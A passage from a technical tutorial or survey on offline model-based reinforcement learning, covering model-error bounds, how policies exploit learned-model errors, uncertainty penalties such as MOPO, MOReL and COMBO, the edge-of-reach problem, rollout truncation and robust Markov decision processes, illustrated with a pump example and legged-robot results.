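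2 × [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ) ]

Extending a rollout beyond k steps now helps as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error ε_m′ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and none if it is 0.1 or more.

In MBPO's experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained a worse policy, and with 500-step rollouts the policy failed to learn effectively. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard algorithm without a model did after 3 million.

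These results only partly carry over to offline training. MBPO collects real data with recent versions of its own policy, which keeps ε_π small and lets fresh data correct the model. An offline policy can move far from the policies that produced the log, and cutting its rollouts short causes other failures, which the next section covers. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a later algorithm that varies rollout length by ending each rollout when the model's uncertainty becomes too high.

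### Why optimising is worse than evaluating

The lemma concerns a policy chosen without reference to the model, but training chooses the policy that does best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the trained policy's shortfall from the truly best policy is at most the sum of the model's errors on the two policies, since the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the trained one. The bound on the shortfall is therefore twice the bound on the error for a single policy.

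A larger problem than the factor of two is that the search favours policies that the model overvalues. Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 policies that would all earn exactly 50 on the real system, and the model's estimate of each is off by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of the 1,000 lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to earn about 66 when it will earn 50. With a million candidates, the winner appears to earn about 74.

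When the policies really differ, searching still helps, but the model overestimates the gain. If the true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 5, the policy that looks best out of 1,000 scores about 73 in the model but earns about 61 in the real environment. That is a gain of 11 over a random choice, rather than the predicted 23.

Real training is worse than this example in that a dynamics model's errors have causes an optimiser can find and exploit, unlike independent noise. If a simulated robot's foot gains a little energy whenever it strikes the ground at a certain angle, a training algorithm can learn to use that angle at every stride. Researchers call it model exploitation when an optimiser finds behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where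 an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes.

In the pump example, exploitation turns an apparent gain into a loss. *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) splits a change in return like this one into a part due to the policy and a part due to the dynamics. In the faulty model, switching from slow to fast raises the return from 10 to 20, a gain of 10. Moving the fast policy from the model to the real pump lowers the return by 16.4. The operator who makes the switch therefore loses 6.4 overall.

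Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the worst case as a reinforcement learning problem in which the size of the model's one-step error at each state and action replaces the real reward. If the value functions are smooth, the return of the policy that collects the most error, multiplied by a constant, bounds the gap between any policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment. Ordinary training favors policies that reach model errors only when those errors raise the predicted return.

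Policies don't always exploit model errors. Janner and colleagues compared a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment and found them highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They credit the short rollouts, which leave a policy little room to exploit the model's errors. But unlike in offline training, their model kept learning from data collected by the current policy.

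### Coverage

In a model fitted to data, large errors survive mostly where the data are thin. The usual measure of thinness is the concentrability coefficient. If ν(s, a) is the share of the log with state s and action a, the coefficient of a policy π is

C_π = the largest value, over all s and a, of d_π(s, a) / ν(s, a)

The average of any error under the policy is then at most C_π times its average over the log. Ross and Bagnell build their mismatch factor from ratios of this kind.

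The faulty pump model has an average error of only 0.7% on the log, because its total-variation error is ½ on fast hours and zero on slow hours, and only 3 of the 203 logged hours are fast. The policy "always fast" spends 18% of its time on fast hours with a sound pump, against 1.5% in the log, so the model's average error under this policy is about 12 times higher, or 9%. (The log contains no worn-out pump either, but the model correctly assigns zero earnings to one, so this adds no error.) Values in the model range from 0 to 20, and 9 × 20 × 0.09 roughly equals the gap of 16.4, so poor coverage accounts for the whole gap in this case.

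Poor coverage lets the optimiser exploit model error. If no policy had a coefficient above 2, no policy could face more than twice the model's average error on the log, and the optimiser would find little to exploit. When some policies have coefficients in the thousands, a model with a tiny average error can be badly wrong about them, and the optimiser tends to pick the ones whose returns the model overestimates. Dann and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for all policies of interest at once, and point out that it is void if the data don't cover the states that an exploiting policy would visit. Uncertainty penalties, discussed in the next section, are meant to steer the optimiser away from such policies.

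In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the bound on the error in a policy's return grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of logged steps and C is a coverage coefficient of this type. A million steps with a coefficient of 100 therefore give about the same bound as 10,000 steps drawn from the policy itself.

The coefficient can be infinite. In the delay example, operators who always push with u = −0.36x leave a log with one action for each state. Any other gain requires actions that the log never contains, so a fitted model could predict the operators' data exactly and still recommend the unstable gain of 1.36. More varied pushes would make the coefficient finite, but they wouldn't fix that model, which leaves out the previous action. With good coverage, more data can remove parametric error. If the model's structure is wrong, some error remains,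 and coverage only limits how much a new policy can magnify it.

### Objective mismatch

Maximum likelihood fits the model to predict the logged next states, regardless of how much return they lead to. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the model's accuracy, but the goal is high return, and better accuracy need not increase return. The researchers compared 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated two-legged runner by using each model with a planner to control its system. Likelihood showed no clear relation to reward on test data spread over the whole state space, but did show a trend on data from expert trajectories.

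They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, so choosing between the two models by likelihood would have favored the worse one. In their survey of proposed solutions, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the chosen actions.

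*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports a more controlled test. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a flickering light. The test added noise to the true dynamics of either group and used the same planner with each resulting model. In two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the planner succeeded 97% of the time when the noise was on the distractions and 37% when it was on the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, including seven learned ones, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers.

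The design favours that result, because the planner uses only the relevant numbers and the experimenters knew which ones those were. When Wang and colleagues estimated relevance from a learned model, as an engineer would have to, the result was negative. Relevance also changes with the task. A colour that was irrelevant in one task marked the correct goal in another, and the ranking of the models reversed.

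Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sim2Act* that a simulator learned from supply-chain records can predict rewards well on average while its errors on rarely tried actions change which action looks best. They therefore give more weight in training to the state-action pairs with the largest errors. On three datasets, the simulator's overall accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the strongest alternative, which suggests that the reweighting does little harm.

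### Training the model for its use

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning, but is neither necessary nor achievable with finite capacity. If some errors must remain, the engineer would like them to fall where they do no harm. The exact form of the simulation lemma suggests how, because the transition probabilities enter it only through the average value of the next state. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues turned this into a training loss in 2017, called value-aware model learning:

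loss(P̂) = average over logged (s, a) of the largest value, over V in 𝒱, of | E_P̂ V(s′) − E_P* V(s′) |²

Here 𝒱 is a set of possible value functions, since the final one isn't known in advance. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the loss ignores any feature of the next observation that is irrelevant to every function in 𝒱. For example, if a camera image includes a screen showing static, a model trained by maximum likelihood uses capacity to model the static, while one trained with the value-aware loss does not.

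According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when 𝒱 contains every function whose slope is at most C, the loss equals C² times the squared Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it is small when a prediction is only slightly off.

Finding the worst V at every step takes a lot of computation, so a 2018 version, IterVAML, uses only the current estimate of the value function. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes VaGraM, a related method that takes less computation. It scales the ordinary prediction loss by the slope of the current value estimate, so errors count for more in directions where that estimate changes steeply.

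A model trained for one value function may be wrong for another. Jiang gives an example in which an action leads to room A or room C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A wrong model predicts that the action always leads to room B, where either choice earns ½. If the data come from a policy that moves at random, all three rooms are worth ½ under that policy, so a value-aware loss using its values is zero for the wrong model. But a policy that goes left in A and right in C earns 1, while the wrong model predicts ½.

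Jiang criticizes the loss used to train MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. This loss replays logged actions in the model and compares predicted rewards with real ones. In the example, even with unlimited data, the wrong model has a loss of ¼ and the true model has a loss of ½. Jiang also proves that in deterministic environments the number of samples this loss needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the log covers every relevant state and action well.

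Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, explain why the true model can get a higher loss than a wrong one. IterVAML should compare two averages, but in practice it uses samples from the model, so its expected value is the intended loss plus the variance of the value across the model's own predictions. This variance raises the loss of a model that is random because the world is random, while a model with too little randomness avoids the increase. In Jiang's example, the variance is exactly the missing ¼. They correct the loss by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. On small random decision problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest error in predicted values, except where the dynamics were nearly deterministic.

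The other common objection is that such losses are hard to optimise. Early in training the value estimate is nearly meaningless, so a loss built on it gives the model little information about the dynamics, and earlier studies found IterVAML unstable. Voelcker and colleagues obtained stable training by running the model on a learned internal representation of the state. They usually added a second loss, which trains the model to predict the next internal representation. With these changes, IterVAML matched or beat the MuZero loss on simulated humanoid and dog bodies. On the humanoid tasks it made little progress without the second loss. That loss is a form of prediction accuracy, so the version that worked is a compromise between the two objectives. These experiments were also online, with fresh data throughout.

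Policy-aware model learning makes the model's loss depend on the policy in training. In the version that Romina Abachi and colleagues proposed in 2020, the aim is for the model to yield the same policy gradient as the real system, meaning the same direction for improving the policy. For offline data, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, derive a loss that reweights the log:

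loss(P̂) = − average over logged (s, a, s′) of ω(s, a) log P̂(s′ | s, a), where ω(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / ν(s, a)

Training alternates between improving the policy and refitting the model with new weights, and the results on D4RL were competitive with other offline methods. The weights are the ratios whose maximum is the concentrability coefficient. When coverage is poor, a few logged steps receive most of the weight, and reweighting cannot add steps that the log lacks. The weights must also be estimated. Yang and colleagues do this with an iterative update that provably converges on finite problems if the policy stays close to the one that produced the log.

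Dann and colleagues go further and train the model against every policy at once. Their objective is

minimise over P̂ the largest value, over policies π, of | V_π(P*) − V_π(P̂) |

In practice, a second network learns to tell real transitions from modelled ones, and a data-collecting policy goes where that network detects the largest errors. On five simulated control systems, starting from data that under-represented the difficult regions, this reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with maximum likelihood. On the pendulum, the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, a trade-off the objective is meant to make.

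They then trained policies for four control tasks entirely inside the finished simulators. These policies came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, while policies trained in a maximum-likelihood simulator with the same architecture failed on three. Building each simulator had taken a million steps in the real environment, and the two methods collected different data, one by seeking errors and the other by seeking reward. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, and an engineer with a fixed log of data could adopt only the loss.

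## Pessimism about what the data do not cover

Pessimism guards against model exploitation by lowering the estimated value of behaviour that the log barely covers, so a policy chooses such behaviour only when the predicted gain exceeds the penalty. In 2020, two groups built the algorithms MOPO and MOReL on this idea, and COMBO followed in 2021. Newer methods outperform all three on benchmarks, but researchers have since used MOPO's penalty to train walking robots, and its derivation makes the assumptions behind pessimism easy to see.

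### A lower bound on the real return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from the exact simulation lemma with the roles of the model and the real system swapped. This version averages over what the policy visits in the model, and uses the real values:

V̂(s₀) − V(s₀) = γ/(1 − γ) × average over (s, a) from d̂_π of G(s, a), where G(s, a) = E_P̂ V(s′) − E_P* V(s′)

Here d̂_π is the policy's occupancy in the model. This form suits training because rollouts in the model supply the samples. But G cannot be computed because it depends on the real dynamics and the real values, so the derivation replaces it with an upper bound.

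If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds c = r_max/(1 − γ), and |G| is at most c times the model's total-variation error. Now suppose the engineer has a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as this error at every state and action. Then |G| ≤ c·u, and

V(s₀) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × average over (s, a) from d̂_π of [ R(s, a) − λu(s, a) ], with λ = γc.

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the model after we subtract λu from every reward. Every policy's real return is at least this high, so training on the reduced rewards maximises a lower bound on the real return.

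The bound also limits how much the trained policy can lose by being cautious. Let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u that a policy π collects in the model. The trained policy's real return is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π. That in turn falls short of π's real return by at most 2λε(π), once for the penalty itself and once because the model may undervalue π. Therefore

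real return of the trained policy ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π), for every policy π.

If π is the policy that produced the log, ε(π) should be small, and the trained policy should do about as well as π or better. If π is the best policy, the guarantee is strong only if the model is accurate on the states and actions that policy visits.

In the pump example, rewards go up to 2 and γ is 0.9, so c is 20 and λ is 18. In the model fitted to the three lucky hours, with u = ½ (the true error) for fast hours and 0 for slow ones, the reward for running fast drops from 2 to −7, and training chooses "always slow". Since ε is zero for that policy, its return is guaranteed to be at least 10, which is the best possible. The lower bound can be very loose for other policies, such as running fast forever, which has a penalised return of −70 but a real return of 3.6.

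An engineer could get such a u by counting. Three fast hours without wear are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of wear as high as 63%, so u = 0.63 would be a fair bound. The bound shrinks as wear-free hours accumulate, and after 53 of them the penalised model begins to favour running fast. It takes 26 hours to show that the chance of wear is below one in nine, where running fast is in fact the better choice. The penalised model needs more hours because the penalty multiplies every error by the largest value that any state could have.

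The method depends on u being a true bound. An ensemble fitted to the three lucky hours gives u = 0 for fast hours, so changing λ has no effect.

### MOPO in practice

For neural networks, no method yields a u with such a guarantee, and the λ from the theory is too large to use. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99, so a 1% error at a step wipes out almost the whole reward. MOPO keeps the form of the penalty and gives up the guarantee:

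1. Fit several neural networks to the log, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Set u(s, a) to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.
3. Start from a random logged state, run the current policy in the model for a few steps, and record each reward minus λu.
4. Update the policy on a mix of these steps and logged ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with λ set by hand.

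Apart from the penalty, MOPO is MBPO run on a fixed log, so comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect. MOPO scored higher on eleven of twelve D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, with an average of 37 against MBPO's 24. The absolute scores were modest. On the dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs of Hopper, the one-legged robot, MOPO scored 24, while a policy that copied the logged actions scored 112.

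MOPO did better on a test designed to reward going beyond the logged data. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the log, 2,971 for MBPO, which has no uncertainty penalty, and 1,070 for the best method without a model. In this test the model generalised well beyond the log even without the penalty. In a second test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. MBPO scored 14 and MOPO 2,531, but the best method without a model, which stays close to the logged actions, scored 2,333.

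### Halting states and lowered values

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the engineer can guarantee that the model's total-variation error there is at most α. An unknown pair sends the rollout to an artificial state called HALT, where the policy receives −κ at every step and can never leave. In the pump example with κ = 2, running fast earns 2 once and then −2 forever, for a total of −16.

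Suppose that all rewards lie between −R and R, that κ = R, and that the planner works perfectly and the starting states are known. The trained policy then falls short of the best one by at most

4γRα/(1 − γ)² + 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps the best policy takes on the real system before it first meets an unknown pair. More data shrinks α, and with it the first term. The second term stays if the log never covers what the best policy does. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it is 73 if the best policy leaves the known region after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it does so after 500.

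MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each risky step, so a policy can cross a short uncertain stretch and carry on, while in MOReL the first unknown step ends the rollout. Yu and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage of the softer penalty. The hard threshold has a different advantage, since the uncertainty estimate u only has to separate known state-action pairs from unknown ones and its size doesn't have to be accurate.

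*COMBO* dispenses with u. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are unreliable, and change the value estimates instead. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Each update pushes Q down on state-action pairs from model rollouts and up on pairs from the log. For a table of values, the result is

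Q(s, a) ← usual Bellman target − β × [ρ(s, a) − ν(s, a)] / m(s, a)

where ρ is the pair's share of the rollouts, ν is its share of the log, m is its share of the mixed training data, and β sets the strength. A pair that is common in rollouts and rare in the log loses value, and a pair equally common in both is unaffected.

This helps in the pump example, where an ensemble would not detect the model's error. Fast hours are 1.5% of the log. If training mixes rollouts and logged steps equally and β = 1, the two actions look equally good when the policy runs fast in 4.3% of hours. Such a policy earns 8.7 on the real pump, compared with 3.6 for always running fast and 10 for always running slow. A larger β pushes the policy towards the log's 1.5%. *COMBO* does not need to know where the model is wrong, because it penalises whatever differs from the log, including changes that would have been improvements.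 Its proof of a lower bound also needs a suitable β, and *COMBO* lists choosing its settings offline as an open problem.

The three methods are now used mostly as baselines. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares them with later methods on twelve D4RL datasets, using a newer version of D4RL than the one MOPO was first tested on. MOPO averages 70 and COMBO 67. MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises value estimates according to how much they differ across the ensemble's predictions, averages 80. EDAC, which uses no dynamics model, averages 76.

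Another successor tries to measure the model's error instead of assuming a bound on it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, separate the mismatch between training and reality into two parts. Model bias is the difference between the real and learned dynamics, and policy shift is the difference between the policy in training and the one that gathered the data. Their modified reward is

log R(s, a) + α log[ P*(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a) ] + β log[ π(a | s) / π_log(a | s) ]

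The α term applies to steps from the model and the β term to logged steps. Neither ratio is known, so one classifier estimates the first by learning to tell real transitions from modelled ones, and a classifier for actions estimates the second. On average the α term is a penalty, as in MOPO, but the β term rewards the policy for departing from the logged behaviour. Luo and colleagues reason that, without this reward, training on logged data restricts the policy even where the model is accurate. Their scores match or exceed those of earlier methods, which suggests that some of the caution in those methods was unnecessary.

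### The penalty on a walking robot

The choice of λ, which affects benchmark scores in *MOPO*, decides whether a physical robot walks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies the penalty to two robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its model, RWM-U (RWM-O in the first version), uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to process the last 32 observations and actions. Five output networks then each predict a mean and a variance for the next observation. The average of the means is the prediction, and the variance among the means is u. Unlike MOPO's u, it measures only the disagreement among the networks, not the randomness each one predicts.

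The policy trains in rollouts of 100 steps, which is two seconds of movement, on the reward minus λu. When Li and colleagues varied λ, they found three kinds of behaviour:

| Penalty λ | In the model | On the test dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | high reward | falls, collisions or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | reward rises steadily, uncertainty stays controlled | stable walking |
| 2.0 or more | low reward | stands still or makes small, ineffective movements |

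Deployments on the physical robots with λ set to 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 gave the same pattern. The policies trained with a small λ clearly exploited the model, since they received the highest reward inside it. The value 1.0 has no special meaning, because u depends on how the observations are scaled. More importantly, Li and colleagues could identify the right λ only by running the finished policies. Choosing λ by reward inside the model would have led to the worst choice, and an engineer without a trustworthy test environment has no other measure to use.

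For the hardware experiment, they collected data in simulation and on the real ANYmal D with a policy that follows velocity commands, then trained on one million steps in various mixtures of simulated and real data. The policy that collected the data scored 0.79 on the robot, and a policy trained the usual way, by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator, scored 0.88.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the robot |
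|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The best offline policy therefore beat the policy that collected its data by a wide margin. It beat the simulator-trained policy by 0.03, about the size of its own spread across runs. Performance may have declined with more real data because real logs contain few falls. The operators and the collecting policy avoid them, so the model doesn't learn what leads to one. The real data also lacked some signals the simulator provides, such as which feet touch the ground.

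Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, reproduced the effect of λ in simulation. As λ rose, the gap between the return in the model and the return in the simulator shrank. They wrote their own offline training code because Li and colleagues had released only the online version and no dataset. Their result independently supports the effect of the penalty, but not the hardware scores.

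### Collapse under a perfect model

Removing model error can make these methods much worse, which suggests that model error is not what holds them back. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator that had produced the data and changed nothing else. Without model error, every uncertainty penalty is zero, so all the penalty-based methods reduce to the same procedure. The score fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. On the expert-and-mediocre data for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it fell from 115 to 8.

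The cause is the length of the rollouts. MOPO's proof assumes that training finds the best policy for the whole horizon in the penalised model. In practice, rollouts start from logged states and stop after a few steps to keep errors from compounding, and the algorithm estimates the rest of the return from the value of the last state.

To see what goes wrong, take a log that contains only state A, with rollouts of two steps. From A the policy can move to B or C, from B to C or D, and from C only to B. The rollouts then supply five kinds of step:

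| Step | State whose value the update changes | State whose value the update uses |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | B |
| A → C | A | C |
| B → C | B | C |
| C → B | C | B |
| B → D | B | D |

D appears only in the right-hand column. No policy can reach it before the last step, so no rollout tries an action from D and no update corrects its value. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states. The value network still outputs a value for D. If that value is too high, the update raises the value of B, then of A, and the policy learns to go to D. Because one network computes all the values, raising those of B and A tends to raise D's as well, and the estimates can climb without limit. An online learner would go to D, learn its actual value, and correct the estimate.

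Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a simple environment where the policy moves a point around a plane. They used a perfect model but cut rollouts from the full 30 steps to 10. The policy improved at first, then moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. The failure disappeared when they supplied correct values at just the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

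On D4RL the evidence is less direct but hard to explain otherwise. The value estimates grew so large that justifying them would have required rewards of about 100 million from the model, yet the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value networks and uses their lowest estimate as the target of each update. The networks give similar estimates at states that the updates train, so taking the lowest has little effect there, but their estimates differ at edge-of-reach states, where the lowest is cautious. RAVL has no penalty for model uncertainty, yet it averages 77 on the twelve datasets with a learned model, just below MOBILE. It scores between 76 and 109 on the nine datasets with the true dynamics.

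Sims and colleagues found that the old penalties correlate with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, which helps explain why the penalties worked. Ensembles disagree most far from the logged states. Edge-of-reach states also tend to lie there, so a penalty meant for model error lowered their values too. Much of the improvement that MOPO and its successors showed on D4RL is therefore weak evidence that penalties correct model errors. An engineer who improves the model but keeps the penalty could make the policy worse.

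Model error still matters. Sims and colleagues point out that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, which leaves the edge-of-reach problem as the main one. In Li and colleagues' work with robots, however, the rewards inside the model were themselves too high when λ was small, and a perfect value function would not have fixed that. The two failures need different remedies, and an engineer can tell them apart by checking whether the rewards in the rollouts are inflated or only the value estimates.

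### Ending rollouts near the edge of the data

An algorithm can also end the rollout when uncertainty gets too high, instead of penalizing uncertainty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the algorithm counts no reward after the last state, this is equivalent to MOReL with a halting state of value zero. That is pessimistic as long as rewards are positive. In the control system, where the natural reward is −x², zero is the highest possible value, so a policy would learn to enter uncertain states to end the rollout. A large enough halting penalty, as in MOReL, prevents this.

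If the algorithm instead fills in an estimated value after the cut, it can create edge-of-reach states again. Longer rollouts reduce the damage because the estimate has weight γᵏ after k steps. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) relies on this effect to drop the penalty, using disagreement only to end rollouts, which typically run for 64 to 512 steps.

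Long rollouts are safe only if the stopping rule notices when they go wrong, and ensemble disagreement may not. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts from the observation that every step of a rollout can look plausible while the sequence as a whole drifts into something the real system would never do. Its method, by Kim and Sreenath, judges the sequence:

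1. Cut the log into windows of eight consecutive steps, and train a network to place windows from the same part of a trajectory close together.
2. Measure each logged window's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the log, and set a threshold that 95% of them meet.
3. Start a rollout from a logged state, together with the seven real steps before it.
4. After each new step, measure the distance for the latest window. If it exceeds the threshold, discard the step and end the rollout.

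On the simulated cheetah, the model's rollout error rose from 0.03 to 0.14 over ten steps, while the ensemble's disagreement barely changed. The window distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the error, compared with 0.31 for disagreement.

Kim and Sreenath kept only 100 of the 1,000 logged episodes for each of three robots so that the rollouts would affect the results. The table shows the scores.

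| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 episodes, no rollouts | 93 | 92 | 89 |
| 100 episodes, no rollouts | 67 | 61 | 59 |
| Rollouts of 5 steps | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Rollouts of 10 steps | 79 | 72 | 69 |
| Rollouts ended by ensemble disagreement | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| Rollouts ended by window distance | 88 | 85 | 82 |

Most of the gain comes from using the model at all, and a well-chosen fixed rollout length achieves most of it. Window distance scores two to four points higher than disagreement, with a spread of two to three points across five seeds. This advantage is much smaller than its advantage in detecting errors. The underlying policy-learning method also keeps the policy close to the logged actions, which limits how far any rollout can stray, and the stopping rule was not tested without this constraint. The accepted rollouts were also short, averaging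 four to six steps.

Zymla and colleagues use the same idea earlier, while fitting the dynamics model. Their model for ANYmal D learns by predicting many steps ahead from its own predictions, which is wasteful while it is still inaccurate. They therefore end each training rollout once the disagreement among five output networks passes a threshold, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves. This took 72% fewer rollout steps than always predicting 32 steps ahead, and lowered the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. The uncertainty was useful for finding a good schedule, but a script that replayed the same rollout lengths without using the uncertainty did equally well. Policies trained in the two kinds of model showed no clear difference.

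### When the target differs from the log

These methods measure how far a policy strays from the data, but not whether the data describe the environment where the policy will run. Suppose the log holds 10,000 fast hours from a pump whose chance of wear is 2%. With this much data on running fast, every member of an ensemble agrees, and the estimate is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The penalty is therefore at most 18 × 0.003, or about 0.05 per hour. In the model, running fast is worth 16.9, compared with 10 for running slow, so training correctly chooses it. If the policy then controls a pump of another make with a 50% chance of wear, it earns 3.6.

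The same applies to the control system. If the log comes from a system where pushes act at once, and includes many varied pushes, the model will be accurate, the penalty small, and the chosen gain close to 1.2. That gain makes a target system with a one-step delay unstable.

The proof requires u to bound the distance between the model and the target dynamics, but any u estimated from the log can only bound the distance between the model and the dynamics that produced the log. Adding the same safety margin Δ to u everywhere does not fix this, because it subtracts the same amount, λΔ/(1 − γ), from the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The margin helps only if it is larger for some actions than for others. For the pump, setting such a margin requires knowing in advance that a different make is likely to handle fast running differently.

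The penalty fails in much the same way when the model omits a variable. If the logged system has the delay and the model leaves out the previous push, the fitted model has the same leftover noise at every state. MOPO's penalty is then constant, and training still picks the unstable gain of 1.36. Rules that keep the policy near the log do better here. The operators' pushes change smoothly, so the window method would reject rollouts with abrupt corrections, and *COMBO* would lower their value. The policy would stay stable by staying close to what the operators did, but it would not find better controllers.

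The hardware results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues improved their results by replacing a fifth of their simulated data with data from the real robot, and no penalty computed from the simulated data could have produced that improvement. Zymla and colleagues ran Li and colleagues' released model on their own simulated data from the same type of robot. Its predictions were no better than always guessing the average, even after they had ruled out a mistake in connecting the model to the data.

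## Planning for the worst model in a set

Uncertainty penalties offer no protection when the target environment differs from the one that produced the log. An engineer can instead write down every model that the target might plausibly match and look for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of them. The collection of models is the uncertainty set, and a decision problem with such a set in place of a single transition model is a robust Markov decision process. Its solution is

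the policy π that maximises [ min over P in 𝒰 of V_π(P) ]

where 𝒰 is the uncertainty set and V_π(P) is the return of π when P is the true model. If 𝒰 contains the target, the policy earns at least its worst-case return there. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build 𝒰 as a confidence region for the true model, so the policy reaches its worst-case return with at least the chosen confidence.

In the pump example, the engineer put the chance of wear in a fast hour between 5% and 50%. Running slow earns 10 anywhere in that range, and running fast earns 3.6 at worst, so the robust policy runs slow. If the true chance is 5%, running fast would earn 13.8, so the operator gives up 3.8 in exchange for a guaranteed 10.

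### The robust Bellman equation

Evaluating every policy under every model is hopeless for large problems. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that Bellman's equation needs only one change:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒰(s, a) of E_p V(s′) ]

Here 𝒰(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. Each update still shrinks the error in the values by a factor of γ, so repeated updates converge as before.

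The extra minimisation is quick to compute for well-chosen sets. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust and ordinary calculations both took about 150 updates, but the robust one ran almost twice as long. With 2,000 states, it ran nearly five times as long.

Iyengar also measured how much reward a robust policy gives up for its protection, using problems where the only decision is when to stop a random process and collect a reward. With sets at 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The two policies differed in only a few states. The worst case came from the same set that the robust policy was designed for, so the comparison doesn't test errors outside that set.

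### Rectangularity

Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent, "nature", that picks the transition probabilities. The robust equation takes a separate minimum in each state and action. That is correct only if the set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another.

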